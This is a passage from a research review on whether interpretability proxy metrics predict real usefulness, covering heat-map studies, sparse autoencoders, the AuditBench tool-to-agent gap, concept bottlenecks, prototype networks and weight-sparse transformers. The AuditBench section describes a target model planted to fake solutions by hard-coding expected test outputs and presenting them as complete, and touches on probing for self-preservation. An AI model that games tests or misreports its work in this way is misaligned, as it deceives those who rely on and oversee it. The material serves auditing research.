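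On ImageNet, people with nearest neighbours did significantly better than people with GradCAM or the detector, and the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people with the confidence score alone. All five groups scored below the 67% they would have got on dogs by rejecting every label. The ranking also depended on the mix of photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match their real frequencies, nearest neighbours did best on dogs too.

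The researchers then tested three proxies, each of which compares a heat map with a box a person drew around the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the map and the box share by the area that either covers. Weakly supervised localisation counts a map as correct if this ratio is above 0.5. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

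This evidence against the proxies is weaker than it looks. The correlations run across photographs within one method, so they show whether a better-placed heat map goes with a better decision about that photograph. A proxy could fail at this and still rank whole methods correctly. People's accuracy on each photograph is also a very noisy measure, because it came from roughly two answers per method. And the researchers used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so "yes" was always the right answer and the correlations don't show whether the proxies predict how well people catch the network's mistakes.

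More seriously, the proxies require a heat map, so they cannot score nearest neighbours, the aid that did best on ImageNet. They would also probably give a high score to the salient-object detector, which finds objects well but contains no information about the network.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared whole methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned about 30 to each condition. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers to seven new images without heat maps. The study defined a method's utility as its users' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who never saw a heat map, combined over the three rounds.

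The experiment used three networks. One distinguished wolves from huskies by the image background, one distinguished two families of leaves, and one often confused two species of fox. Heat maps helped with the wolves, where GradCAM's utility was 1.34, and a little with the leaves, where the best methods scored 1.13. No method significantly helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues used a faithfulness score called Deletion as the proxy. It hides pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. Deletion scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to utility. Some of the methods that were least useful on the wolves and leaves ranked among the best on faithfulness.

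The rankings of the methods on the wolves and leaves tasks did not agree either. Of the 15 pairs of methods, five were in the same order on both tasks, seven were in opposite orders and three were tied on at least one task, so τ is about −0.13. A proxy that gave each method one fixed rank could not have matched both rankings. However, the utilities for leaves ranged only from 1.05 to 1.13, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

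Another score predicted usefulness better. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and the more similar the regions were, the less useful the heat maps were. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. The researchers tested this on only three tasks, while looking for the cause of the failures, so it needs confirming on new ones. The score is also more useful for predicting when heat maps will fail than for choosing among them.

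Predicting a network's answers is a simplified stand-in for debugging. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that such tasks can also mislead.

### When one score confirms another

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with better proxies. They began with a fault in deletion tests. A network that detects security holes in computer code classed one snippet as vulnerable with complete confidence. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient method ranked highest lowered that confidence by 72.3 points, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.1. If random choice beats an explanation, the test is not measuring faithfulness. The likely reason is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. On one set of small photographs, an automatic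 detector classed 10% of the original test images as unfamiliar, and 64% after deletion.

He and colleagues avoid this with three trend tests. One gradually trains a trigger, such as a white square, into a network and saves the network at intervals. For each saved network, they record the probability that the trigger produces the planted answer and how much of the trigger the heat map's top 10% of pixels cover. A faithful method should highlight the trigger more as the network comes to depend on it. In one example, the correlation between the two trends was 0.98 for the plain gradient and 0.61 for LIME. Another test keeps the network fixed and gradually reveals the trigger. The third uses no trigger and checks whether the heat maps stop changing as training settles down.

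To see whether the trend tests help with debugging, He and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. They compared Integrated Gradients with a method that combines it with a squared form of SmoothGrad. The combined method did better on the trend tests. Its heat maps were also more similar to an ideal map that marks only the background, scoring 0.81 against 0.25 for Integrated Gradients alone. They conclude that trend tests can help users choose a method for detecting spurious correlations.

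The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It compared only two methods, and two unrelated scores would rank them in the same order half the time. No analyst took part, so the debugging test is another functionally-grounded score. In the earlier experiments with dog breeds, heat maps that marked a planted background did not reliably lead people to reject the model.

The ideal map is also questionable. When He and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the network's accuracy was 64.6%, so it followed one cue about two thirds of the time and the other the rest of the time. Integrated Gradients highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky, which may describe that network more accurately than the ideal map does. A similar test on birds and dogs by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that such comparisons are fragile, because a squared form of SmoothGrad scored lowest of all the methods against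 the strict ideal map.

The trend tests are a real improvement on deletion, since a random choice of pixels no longer wins, but they still measure only faithfulness.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, enough for a proper ranking. The proxy was an automated interpretability score, for which a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The outcome was the AxBench steering score. Across the 4,005 pairs of autoencoders, τ was 0.30, so the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

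The agreement depended on how sparse the autoencoders were. Among the sparsest, with about 50 features active at a time, τ was 0.54. Among those with 500 or more, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The agreement also vanished when the researchers kept only the features that steered best, which they chose by how much each one changed the model's next-word probabilities. The proxy describes an autoencoder's typical feature, but anyone who wants to steer a model will look for its best ones. The outcome was a language model's rating of steered text, so the study does not show how either score relates to an analyst's success.

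### The tool-to-agent gap

AuditBench lets us compare proxy scores with real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run the full agent every time they adjusted a tool, so they built two static evaluations, in which a tool runs on fixed inputs and nobody interacts with the target. In the single-turn evaluation, a language model reads all of the tool's outputs at once and names ten possible behaviours. In the strong-evidence evaluation, another model knows the true behaviour and judges whether each output reveals it or at least points to the right subject. The strong-evidence score is the share of targets for which at least 10% of the outputs pass.

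Some tools did well on the static evaluations but helped the agent little or not at all. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

**Agents under-use tools.** A static evaluation uses the tool every time, but an agent has to decide to use it. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviours that agents with the unscaffolded version found in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's response with words it would probably have said anyway. If a tool raised success from 35% to 80% whenever an agent used it, but agents used it in only a third of runs, the average success rate would be 50%.

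**Noisy output distracts agents.** Agents that read summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor, questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. A static evaluation cannot measure this distraction, because it gives the analyst no better option to be distracted from. On the easiest group of targets, agents with Petri's summaries scored 5 points below agents with chat alone, and agents with honesty steering scored 11 points below.

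**Agents can have relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis.** When one target gets a programming problem it cannot solve, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the target was faking solutions. Black-box evidence can fail in the same way. Petri's summaries of another target described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

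This last problem makes the strong-evidence score optimistic by design. A judge who already knows that the target fakes test results can see why a feature about programming formats matters, but an agent has to pick that explanation out of hundreds. The single-turn evaluation is stricter because the model must produce the hypothesis itself, but it still avoids the first two problems.

A similar gap between proxy and task scores exists outside interpretability. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests AI agents on the same 100 cases in two forms. When agents received all the evidence and judged whether a proposed action was permitted, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to collect the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they scored 28% to 52%. Part of the difference arises because the judgment test was easy. Every proposed action was valid, so an agent that approved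 everything would have scored 100%.

Static tests are sometimes good predictors. In the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues, results from the one-shot version predicted the full agent's performance well, although memory of the published answers may have helped both.

The size of the gap also depends on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents become more capable. A tool that ranks low today because agents ignore it could rank higher with a better agent.

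### Judging by results and the case for proxies

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both. Their stronger examples include a study that extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

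Orgad and colleagues blame the present situation partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and tests of whether explanations improve people's decisions. Comparisons with outside baselines can change a conclusion substantially, as in AxBench, where prompting beat every steering method.

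One objection, which David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, raises in defense of curiosity-driven work, is that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value and that not every paper must lead to an action, but they want the field to track practical results as it goes. Their criteria include some proxies, such as whether changing a component has the effect that an explanation predicts.

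Neel Nanda and colleagues also want interpretability to solve specific problems, but they recommend proxy tasks so that researchers can improve their methods quickly. The disagreement is narrow because, unlike sparsity, a proxy task such as extracting a secret word from a model has a right answer and allows a comparison with simpler methods. Its value depends on whether success on it predicts success on the real task, which researchers can measure.

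The strongest practical argument for proxies is that they require far fewer agent runs. To tune their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine strengths for each of two steering vectors, 11 thresholds for filtering autoencoder features and 15 for the logit lens. Testing these 44 settings with 16 agent runs on each of their 12 development targets would have taken 8,448 runs, nearly three quarters as many as the main experiment. Static evaluations made the tuning feasible. The tuning compared versions of the same tool, where differences in how agents use it probably matter less than they do between tools.

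Proxy scores can also keep developers from rejecting a promising method too early. The raw output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use. A test with the agent alone would have shown no uplift, and the developers would not have known whether useful information was missing from the output or just hard to find. The strong-evidence score distinguishes the two cases, so developers can tell whether to improve the presentation or abandon the tool. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly suggested that formal scores might suit immature methods.

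Some human tests are inexpensive, though. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, so testing all six of their methods in all three scenarios would cost roughly $900. Lay people can't replace radiologists or security auditors, but at that price a developer can use them to check a proxy on a simplified task before relying on it.

A proxy with a modest correlation may be good enough to decide which methods analysts should test. In the five-method example, a developer who had analysts test only the three methods with the highest overlap would save two fifths of their time and still find method B. But a developer who made the final choice by overlap score would release method A, and analysts did worse with that method than with no heat map.

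## Interpretable-by-design image classifiers on debugging and editing tasks

The heat maps and sparse autoencoders in the proxy tests are post-hoc tools. Supporters of interpretable-by-design models say that flaws in an image classifier are easier to find and fix when people can read part of it directly.

A fair test of this claim has to compare the readable classifier with a dense one. The two should be equally accurate, or the experimenter should state how much accuracy the readable one gives up. Analysts who work on the dense classifier should have the best post-hoc tool. Both groups need similar analysts, the same time and the same task, and a third group should work without any explanation.

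An experiment that compares a readable classifier before and after an edit, but leaves out the dense classifier, can make the edit look better than it is. Suppose the readable classifier is right on 62% of images from a new setting, and an analyst's edit raises this to 72%. If the dense classifier scores 75% on those images, the edit has only recovered some of the accuracy lost by using the readable design.

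### Sparse final layers

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called deep features, and the final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a standard network, has 2,048 deep features, so its final layer has about two million weights for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the trained network and refitted only this layer, so that each class depends on a few features. An analyst still needs a post-hoc tool to work out what each feature responds to.

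They used a statistical method called the elastic net. For a single numerical output, it chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2*N*) ‖*X*β + β₀ − *y*‖² + λ [ ½(1 − α) ‖β‖² + α ‖β‖₁ ],

where *X* holds the features of *N* training images, *y* holds the correct outputs and β₀ is a constant. The term ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The version for classification replaces the squared error with a loss on class probabilities.

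The absolute-value term removes features by setting their weights to zero. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the fit moves each weight towards zero by λα, stopping at zero, then divides the result by 1 + λ(1 − α). With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, weights of 0.50, 0.08 and −0.03 become about 0.40, 0 and 0. With α = 0, they become about 0.45, 0.07 and −0.03, so all three features stay in use.

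Wong and colleagues repeated the fit with progressively weaker penalties, producing layers that ranged from empty to dense. They chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, about 20 to 30 features per class are enough for accuracy close to the dense layer's. The table also shows how well each layer does with only the ten largest weights for each class.

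| Network | Dense layer (%) | Sparse layer (%) | Dense, top ten only (%) | Sparse, top ten only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.2 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| Places-10, standard | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |

(Researchers train a "robust" network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its images, which makes pictures of its features easier to recognise. Places-10 has ten kinds of scene.)

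The loss of accuracy is small on ImageNet and about six points on Places-10. The Places-10 classifiers show why sparsity might help with debugging. The dense layer still scored 81.2% without its top ten features, so an analyst who read and deleted those ten would have changed very little. The sparse layer fell to 10%, which is chance, without its top ten.

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse layer better than the dense one by asking crowd workers to predict a robust network's behaviour. Workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight, and chose which of three photographs the network would match most strongly with that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

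This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. The layers were about equally accurate, and workers had the same task and the same kind of feature pictures for both. Guessing is a reasonable stand-in for a group without explanations, since workers didn't know the class. But the sparse layer used about 39 features per class and the dense one up to 2,048, so workers could learn much more about the sparse layer from five features. A heat map or another tool that summarises the whole dense network might have narrowed the gap.

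### The feature behind an error

A second experiment is closer to debugging. For an image *x* that the network wrongly assigns to class *p* instead of its true class *l*, Wong and colleagues scored each feature by

γ<sub>i</sub> = (*W*<sub>pi</sub> − *W*<sub>li</sub>) × *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*),

where *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the feature's activation and *W* holds the layer's weights. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, a weight of 0.4 for the wrong class and a weight of 0.1 for the true one. Its score is 0.9. If the wrong class leads by 0.6, setting this feature to zero puts the true class ahead by 0.3.

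Setting the highest-scoring feature to zero corrected the prediction for 5,673 images, or 26% of the errors, though the paper's main text puts the share at over 30%. This means about one error in four had a cause simple enough for a person to inspect, but the causes may differ because each image had its own highest-scoring feature.

Crowd workers then looked at 1,330 of these images, each shown with pictures of two features and no class names. One feature contributed most to the true class, and the other was either the feature behind the error or one drawn at random from all 2,048. Workers said the feature behind the error matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the random feature. They also preferred it to the true class's feature 60.1% of the time.

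The formula had already picked out the cause of the error, so the workers only confirmed that the pattern was visible in the image. That could help a developer decide what to do next. For example, one network made an error because of a feature for red tips, which it associated with maracas, so a developer might add pictures of maracas without red tips to the training data. A random feature is also an easy control, and a feature that was strongly active on the image but did not cause the error would be a harder one.

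The experiment did not include a dense layer for comparison, although the same score can be calculated for one. It also left out the three quarters of errors that removing a single feature did not correct.

A text classifier with a flaw that nobody planted provides better evidence for debugging. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to a model that detects toxic comments and to a later version whose developers had tried to stop it from treating mentions of religion or nationality as toxic. Words about identity made up 43% of the word clouds for the later version's features of non-toxic comments, which suggested that it had learned the opposite bias. To check, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, which changed the prediction to non-toxic for 74.4% of the comments with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense layer.

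The sparse layer therefore helped reveal a fault in the dense model too, and it was harder to see in the dense layer's own weights. But the researchers read the word clouds themselves, and no other group searched the dense model with the best available tools.

### Classifiers that use named concepts

With a sparse layer, the analyst has to work out what the features mean. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named concepts, such as "stripes", and uses only those to choose a class. The original version needs concept labels for the training images, which take a lot of work to produce. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids the need for these labels by converting an existing network.

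They first find a direction *c* for each concept in the network's activations. They get it from example images, as TCAV does, or from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same space. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for image *x*, the image's score for the concept is

(*f*(*x*) · *c*) / ‖*c*‖².

For *f*(*x*) = (3, 1) and *c* = (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A sparse linear layer then computes the class from the concept scores. If the class "keyboard" has a weight of 0.8 for this concept, the concept adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the "keyboard" total. An analyst can read the list of weights and delete any that look wrong.

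How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends on its concepts. On one collection of skin-lesion images, a bottleneck of eight medical concepts had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection, it had an AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original, although the second gap is considerable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, or to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP.

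A hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses all of the network's activations to make up for what the concepts miss. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 68.0% on CIFAR-100, but people can't interpret the second predictor. If an analyst deletes a spurious concept from the bottleneck, information about it may still reach the output through that predictor.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested editing on classes that appeared alongside a particular concept in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. In one case, every training photograph of a table included a dog, and no test photograph of a table did. They first deleted the known spurious concept themselves, which raised average accuracy across ten such cases from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose to 75.0% when they also scaled up the class's remaining weights to make up for the deleted one. For example, if a class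 has weights of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wood" and 0.1 for "legs", deleting "dog" leaves a total of 0.4, so they multiply the other two by 2.5 to bring the total back to 1. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting gave 85.9%.

In the user study, thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers worked on nine cases each, without being told which concept was spurious. For each case, they saw the classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which concepts to delete. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. The table gives accuracy on the affected class in the test setting.

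| Edit | Concept bottleneck (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Random deletion | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Users' deletions | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Greedy deletion | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | 82.4 | 85.6 |

Randomly deleting as many of the ten concepts as the user had deleted slightly reduced accuracy, so the users' choices mattered. Greedy deletion removed the same number, each time choosing the concept whose removal most improved test accuracy, which a real analyst couldn't do without images from the new setting. Users achieved more than 80% of the gain from greedy deletion and about half of the gain from fine-tuning. All 30 users improved the bottleneck's average accuracy, and 26 improved it in at least six of the nine cases.

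The task was easier than an audit. Deleting "cat" from a list of concepts for "keyboard" takes little expertise. Every case had a flaw, and the interface showed only the affected class, so the study didn't measure whether people would damage a classifier that had no flaw. The table also doesn't show whether deletions affected the other classes.

Random deletion is a good placebo, and the same people used both the bottleneck and the hybrid. But no arm had analysts try to remove the spurious signal from the original dense network, for instance by deleting sparse autoencoder features as SHIFT does. The results therefore show that people can improve a concept bottleneck quickly, but not that a developer who wants a classifier without shortcuts should build a bottleneck.

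### What happens without retraining

Deleting concepts can also make a classifier worse. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in a post-hoc concept bottleneck and in PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches learned in training. The students knew that such models can pick up shortcuts, and the instructions gave snow behind wolves as an example.

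The classifiers distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, or cats from dogs. Of the 4,795 bird training images, 3,498 showed landbirds on land, 1,057 showed waterbirds on water, and only 184 showed landbirds on water and 56 showed waterbirds on land. The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of these four combinations. For cats and dogs, the misleading background was an indoor or outdoor setting.

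| Worst-group accuracy (%) | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Bottleneck, birds | Bottleneck, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing background concepts alone helped PIP-Net slightly but badly hurt the concept bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net uses about 100 to 200 concepts and the bottleneck only 10 to 30. Three of the bottleneck's five main concepts for waterbirds were "beach", "harbor" and "lake", so removing the background left it with few concepts for recognizing them.

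Ordinary retraining on the same biased images did not solve the problem, because the background still predicted the bird. After retraining, the bottleneck's main concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, uses the students' choices to reweight the training images. It records how strongly each image activates the unwanted concepts, then copies these records and shuffles the copies' class labels, which breaks the link between background and bird. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish the original records from the shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image's record a probability η of being shuffled, the image's weight is η / (1 − η).

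With perfect background labels, the ideal weights could be calculated directly. If background and bird type were unrelated, about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 of the images would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so each should have a weight of about 15. The weights estimated from one student's choices averaged 7.1 for these images and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. This correction is in the right direction but too small, because the concept activations identify the background imperfectly. CBDebug also blends unwanted concepts into some images without changing the label, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

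The concept bottleneck's 51.9% on birds has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions, and pairs of students who examined the same bottleneck agreed on only about half of the concepts. Reweighting without blending scored higher there, at 55.6%. When GPT-3.5, rather than the students, marked the concepts, removal alone cut worst-group accuracy on birds to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%.

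Differences in setup may explain why deleting concepts did harm in the student study but added ten points on its own in the earlier user study. The earlier users chose from the ten main concepts for one class, and the researchers scored only that class. The students reviewed all the concepts the bottleneck used, and the researchers scored the worst of four groups. Deletion is probably safe only when enough useful concepts remain.

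The closest comparison to a group without explanations was a pair of automatic methods that try to reduce reliance on shortcuts without anyone reading the model. One of them, Learning from Failure, brought PIP-Net to 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs, about a point better than having people read the concepts and delete some. CBDebug beat Learning from Failure by 4.0 and 1.3 points, so the students' judgements added something, at least on birds. All of these methods started from a readable model, and none used a dense classifier with post-hoc tools.

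### Editing prototype networks

PIP-Net is a prototype network. The best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet, learns small patches of training images as typical parts of each class. For a new picture, it finds the region most similar to each patch and adds up the weighted similarities. An analyst can see, for example, that a patch for a bird species is a piece of sky.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which lets a person click on patches that look misleading and then retrains the network to stop responding to them. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests on PIP-Net, ProtoPDebug left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged. It is also slow, because the person has to wait for the network to retrain before giving more feedback.

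Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, removed the wait by working out many good versions of the network in advance. (A Rashomon set is the set of all models that do about equally well on a task.) They keep the patches fixed and vary only the final weights *w*. Near the best weights *w*\*, the training loss is approximately

*L*(*w*) ≈ *L*(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*),

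where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights with a loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a patch, the method looks for a point in the ellipsoid where that patch's weight is zero. If there isn't one, it reports that the network can't do without the patch.

Suppose two similar patches both have a weight of 1, and *H* has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight is also increased to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095. In one real network, removing a patch roughly doubled the weight of another in the same way.

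Donnelly and colleagues tested this on 18 combinations of dataset and network, removing up to 100 randomly chosen patches from each. Their method kept test accuracy steady, while ProtoPDebug and simply setting weights to zero lowered it. Deleting the patches and refitting the other final weights also kept accuracy steady, so most of the benefit probably comes from refitting.

Removing patches at random tests how much deleting a patch hurts performance, but not whether it fixes a flaw. The method guarantees a low loss on the training data. If those data contain a shortcut, the new weights may rely on a second patch that shows the same shortcut, as when the bird classifier replaced "beach" with "water". Donnelly and colleagues also had users correct a bird classifier with a planted bias, which is a more relevant test. Every method in their accuracy comparison edited a prototype network, so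 the comparison did not include a dense model.

### Prototype networks against heat maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did compare interpretable-by-design classifiers with a standard dense network. It tested explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet against GradCAM heat maps from the standard network. ProtoTree arranges patches in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the image contains the patch. BagNet adds up the evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map for each class.

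In the experiments on bird photographs, crowd workers did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations. A separate group of 50 workers did each task with each method. In the agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions with explanations and picked the right one.

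| | GradCAM on a dense network | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that workers accepted (%) | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that workers accepted (%) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Right choice out of four, when the network was correct (%) | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Average minutes per study | 6.9 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

On the distinction task, people did best with the dense network and its GradCAM heat map. They scored 16.7 points higher than people using ProtoPNet, a gap of about 2.6 times its standard error. But when the dense network was wrong, people with GradCAM chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

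HIVE's agreement task favors ProtoPNet instead. GradCAM users accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, while ProtoPNet users accepted them about 20 points less often. This difference matters more to an analyst looking for errors, so HIVE does not show that heat maps on a dense network are better overall.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. They compared the results with chance rather than with a group given no explanations, because without species names that group would have had no basis for answering. Chance is a suitable baseline for the distinction task, but in the agreement task people without explanations might still accept well over half of the predictions. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

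The tasks also differed between methods. The full ProtoTree explanation overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so workers followed most of the tree's decisions and then made the last two themselves. For ProtoPNet, HIVE left out most of the numbers and asked workers to rate how similar each patch was to the matching region. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at such detailed ratings, and that HIVE hid the activation values that prototype networks use to decide. The simplified version may therefore understate what an experienced analyst could do with the full explanation, though the ProtoPNet study already took twice as long as the GradCAM one.

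The ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own similarity scores (0.06) and no significant positive correlation with ProtoPNet's, which is a problem for debugging. An analyst may assume that the network is matching the colour of a wing patch when it is matching something else. She could then keep a misleading patch or delete a good one.

None of the classifiers had a planted flaw, so HIVE tests whether people can judge single predictions, not whether they can debug a model. Workers also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving. The sparse layer on ImageNet loses less accuracy than that, and the concept bottleneck on CIFAR-100 loses more. The choices were hypothetical,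 and workers made them after learning their scores with the explanations.

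## Interpretable-by-design language models on the same tasks

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so a readable final layer can explain much of its decision, whereas a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, using computations spread over many layers. Two recent projects built readability into language models. Researchers at OpenAI trained models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that a person can trace the remaining connections. Guide Labs trained a model that computes its output partly from named concepts. Both teams tested their own models, mostly with proxy measures that involve no analyst.

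### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer. Its neurons and attention heads read entries of this list, called channels, and write their results back to it. In a dense transformer, every neuron connects to every channel.

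Gao and colleagues cut most of these connections during training. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron can then use only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

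The design should make the circuit behind a given behavior small enough for an analyst to read. To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an automatic procedure removes parts of the model by fixing them at their average activation, and looks for the smallest set of remaining parts that keeps the loss at 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts.

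Averaged over the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a comparable pretraining loss. The full model did much worse on a task when the researchers removed only that task's circuit.

Circuit size is a proxy metric, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the 16-fold gap probably comes from how they count connections. Ten neurons that each read ten channels in a dense layer have 100 connections, while ten neurons that can each read only two channels in a sparse layer have 20. The count falls even if the sparse neurons are just as hard to name. A small circuit may also misrepresent how the full model does the task, a concern Drori raises in the 2026 LessWrong post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

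The researchers supplemented the proxy by reading three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

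The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including those nine, so an analyst might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main components of a circuit that counts brackets have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw does not have.

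### Using a circuit to predict an error

The bracket circuit provided the closest thing to a debugging test. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

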